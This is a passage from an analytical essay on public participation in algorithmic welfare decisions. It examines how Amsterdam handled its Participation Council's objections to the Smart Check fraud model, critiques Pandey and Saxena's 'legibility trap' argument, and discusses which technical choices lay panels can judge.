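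An agency that had run a multiverse analysis could show this too. The invented benefits office could let an applicant enter her details and see how many of its 144 possible systems would flag her. If 140 of them did, she would have reason to look for a problem in her application. If only 20 did, she could ask the office to justify the choices that led to the check.

### Amsterdam's Participation Council says no

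All these methods involve people in shaping or questioning a system on the assumption that it will exist. Amsterdam consulted people who did not want the system at all. Its Participation Council, which advised the city on work and income, had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In late 2021, the Smart Check team gave the council a detailed presentation on the model's purpose, data, variables and bias analysis, and answered questions. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists, "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

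Two more meetings did not persuade the members. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop, because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. The City of Amsterdam summarises its three objections:

| The council's objection | What the city did afterwards |
|---|---|
| Treating age and some other variables as signs of risk is discriminatory | Removed age and other variables that could cause bias |
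| Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities is disproportionate | Used fewer variables and took more care to show responsible use of data, but continued |
| The city uses algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control | Listed the model in the Algorithm Register shortly before the pilot, and told the elected city council about it only in the month set for the start |

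The city acted most clearly on the first objection, which it could meet by changing the model. The other two were about whether the city should use such a model and who should decide. The city describes improvements to the model, but reports no response to the demand to stop except that it went ahead.

The council supported its second objection by noting that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the city would process 1,000 people's data to find about 30 cases of fraud. The city could have replied that Smart Check looked for "investigation worthy" applications, which included errors as well as fraud. The city also expected the model to benefit the people it checked, and projected that it would save up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Whether the data processing was proportionate therefore depended partly on whether the target was fraud alone,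 which the council counted, or both fraud and errors.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system, and that its members feared another scandal. But the council's objections were specific, and the city acted on the first one. The council gave its advice before the city's May 2022 test found heavy bias against migrants and men. When the 2023 pilot produced biased results, van der Vliet said this was one of the reasons the council had opposed the project.

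The council's position also had a weakness, because stopping the project left the city with its caseworkers' biased decisions. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on other problems, such as the cost of living and the duty to document every change in a recipient's circumstances. Hans de Zwart, the city's adviser, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

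The order of events suggests that participation played a smaller role than the city's summary claims. The summary calls that role "crucial" and says that the politicians' concerns that ended the project reflected those of the Participation Council. But the city continued for more than a year after the Participation Council gave its advice, and stopped only when the pilot left it unable to rule out discrimination. The council's clearest effect was on the list of variables.

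The city's politicians abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024, before they discussed the final evaluation in February. According to the municipality's decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), they did so because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not connect the abolition to Smart Check. The city planned to consult organisations that represented recipients until a new arrangement was ready. Rules published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) provide for a new advisory council, open to current and former recipients, their representatives and experts.

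### Does official participation absorb dissent?

Pandey and Saxena argue that what happened to the Participation Council's objections is typical, and they call the problem the *legibility trap*. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it decides in advance which kinds of input to record. It can easily log attendance or a concern about data security, but a demand not to use the system fits none of its categories. The agency can then truthfully say that it consulted people, even though it has no record of the input most likely to restrict it.

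Pandey and Saxena closely read 22 documents about three American cases, including Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. In an updated FAQ from 2019, the county states that "community engagement has been a priority" and mentions six project meetings, three of which were early meetings with "key external stakeholders". A separate evaluation lists the participants as county staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the county let professionals stand in for the community, because none of the documents list families as participants.

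The quoted passages support the narrower finding that the county counted its meetings but did not record families as taking part. This is a serious gap in a record that presents community engagement as a priority. It is less clear that the county filtered out objections to the tool. The evaluation mentions a discussion of whether the tool would collect new data about families, but the record has too little detail to show whether anyone at the meetings also challenged the use of poverty as a sign of risk.

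The evidence for what the county left out is also thinner than for the other two cases. Pandey and Saxena say they included one community-produced document for each case, to compare with the official ones. Their list has such documents for Detroit and Oakland, but all eight Allegheny documents are official. They take the families' criticism from a 2019 academic study that two of the tool's developers co-wrote, so the criticism did reach those two through the study. Families' views were also mixed. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools, but worried about bias and wanted people to stay involved in decisions.

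Pandey and Saxena also claim that the county's 2017 ethical review is framed entirely around predictive accuracy. That is too strong, because Dare and Gambrill, who wrote the review, also discussed racial bias in the data and the use of relatives' records.

Amsterdam complicates the theory further, because the city's own summary clearly records the demand to stop. The demand still did not bind anyone, since the council could only give advice. At least in this case, the council's lack of authority mattered more than how the city kept its records. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check fits the theory better, because it describes the city's assessments and safeguards but does not mention the council or its advice.

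Pandey and Saxena's proposed remedy does address authority. Before the elected council in Oakland, California, approves a surveillance technology, it must consider a privacy commission's advice and find that the technology's benefits outweigh its costs. The commission is independent of the police, the city has to make the case for the technology, and there are annual reports. Even so, a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents that the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to pursue such requests. Legal power is therefore of limited use to a panel without staff to obtain and read the documents.

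### Which choices people can judge

After an introduction of an hour or two, people can judge some choices, including which outcome a service should try to prevent, whether a particular record should count against someone, and whether the agency should use a score at all. Amsterdam's council identified age as a problem, and participants in the child-welfare study gave clear reasons for and against using race. People should also be able to judge a threshold if the agency shows it as numbers of people, such as 60 errors found and 140 honest applicants checked, though none of these studies tested this.

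People need more help to judge fairness measures. They can say whom they want to protect from mistakes, but they need an expert to work out which measure does that and what other groups would lose. They need the same help with reweighting, rules for missing data and the choice between types of model, because the effects can't be seen until someone runs the alternatives. The expert should not work for the team that built the system. One participant in the Delft interviews asked for someone "equally informed but who did not build the system". With such help, a panel could judge the consequences of a technical choice without having to understand the technique well enough to assess it.

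Some disagreements will remain even when everyone understands the question. The 12 people in the child-welfare study split evenly on whether a model should use race, and there is no reason to think a longer interview would have produced agreement. Averaging their answers would hide the split, and asking only the people who agree would be worse.

An agency can first find out whether the disagreement would change the results. Suppose a panel advising the benefits office unanimously rejects one of the three targets, which reduces the 144 systems to 96, but disagrees about which of two rules to use for missing incomes. If both rules lead to nearly the same checks, the office can choose either and explain why. If the choice changes the results for hundreds of applicants, elected politicians should decide in public after considering both sides' reasons. The politicians should also see any advice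 not to build the system and answer it before the office goes ahead. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, felt that politicians there were being informed about Smart Check but not asked to vote on it.
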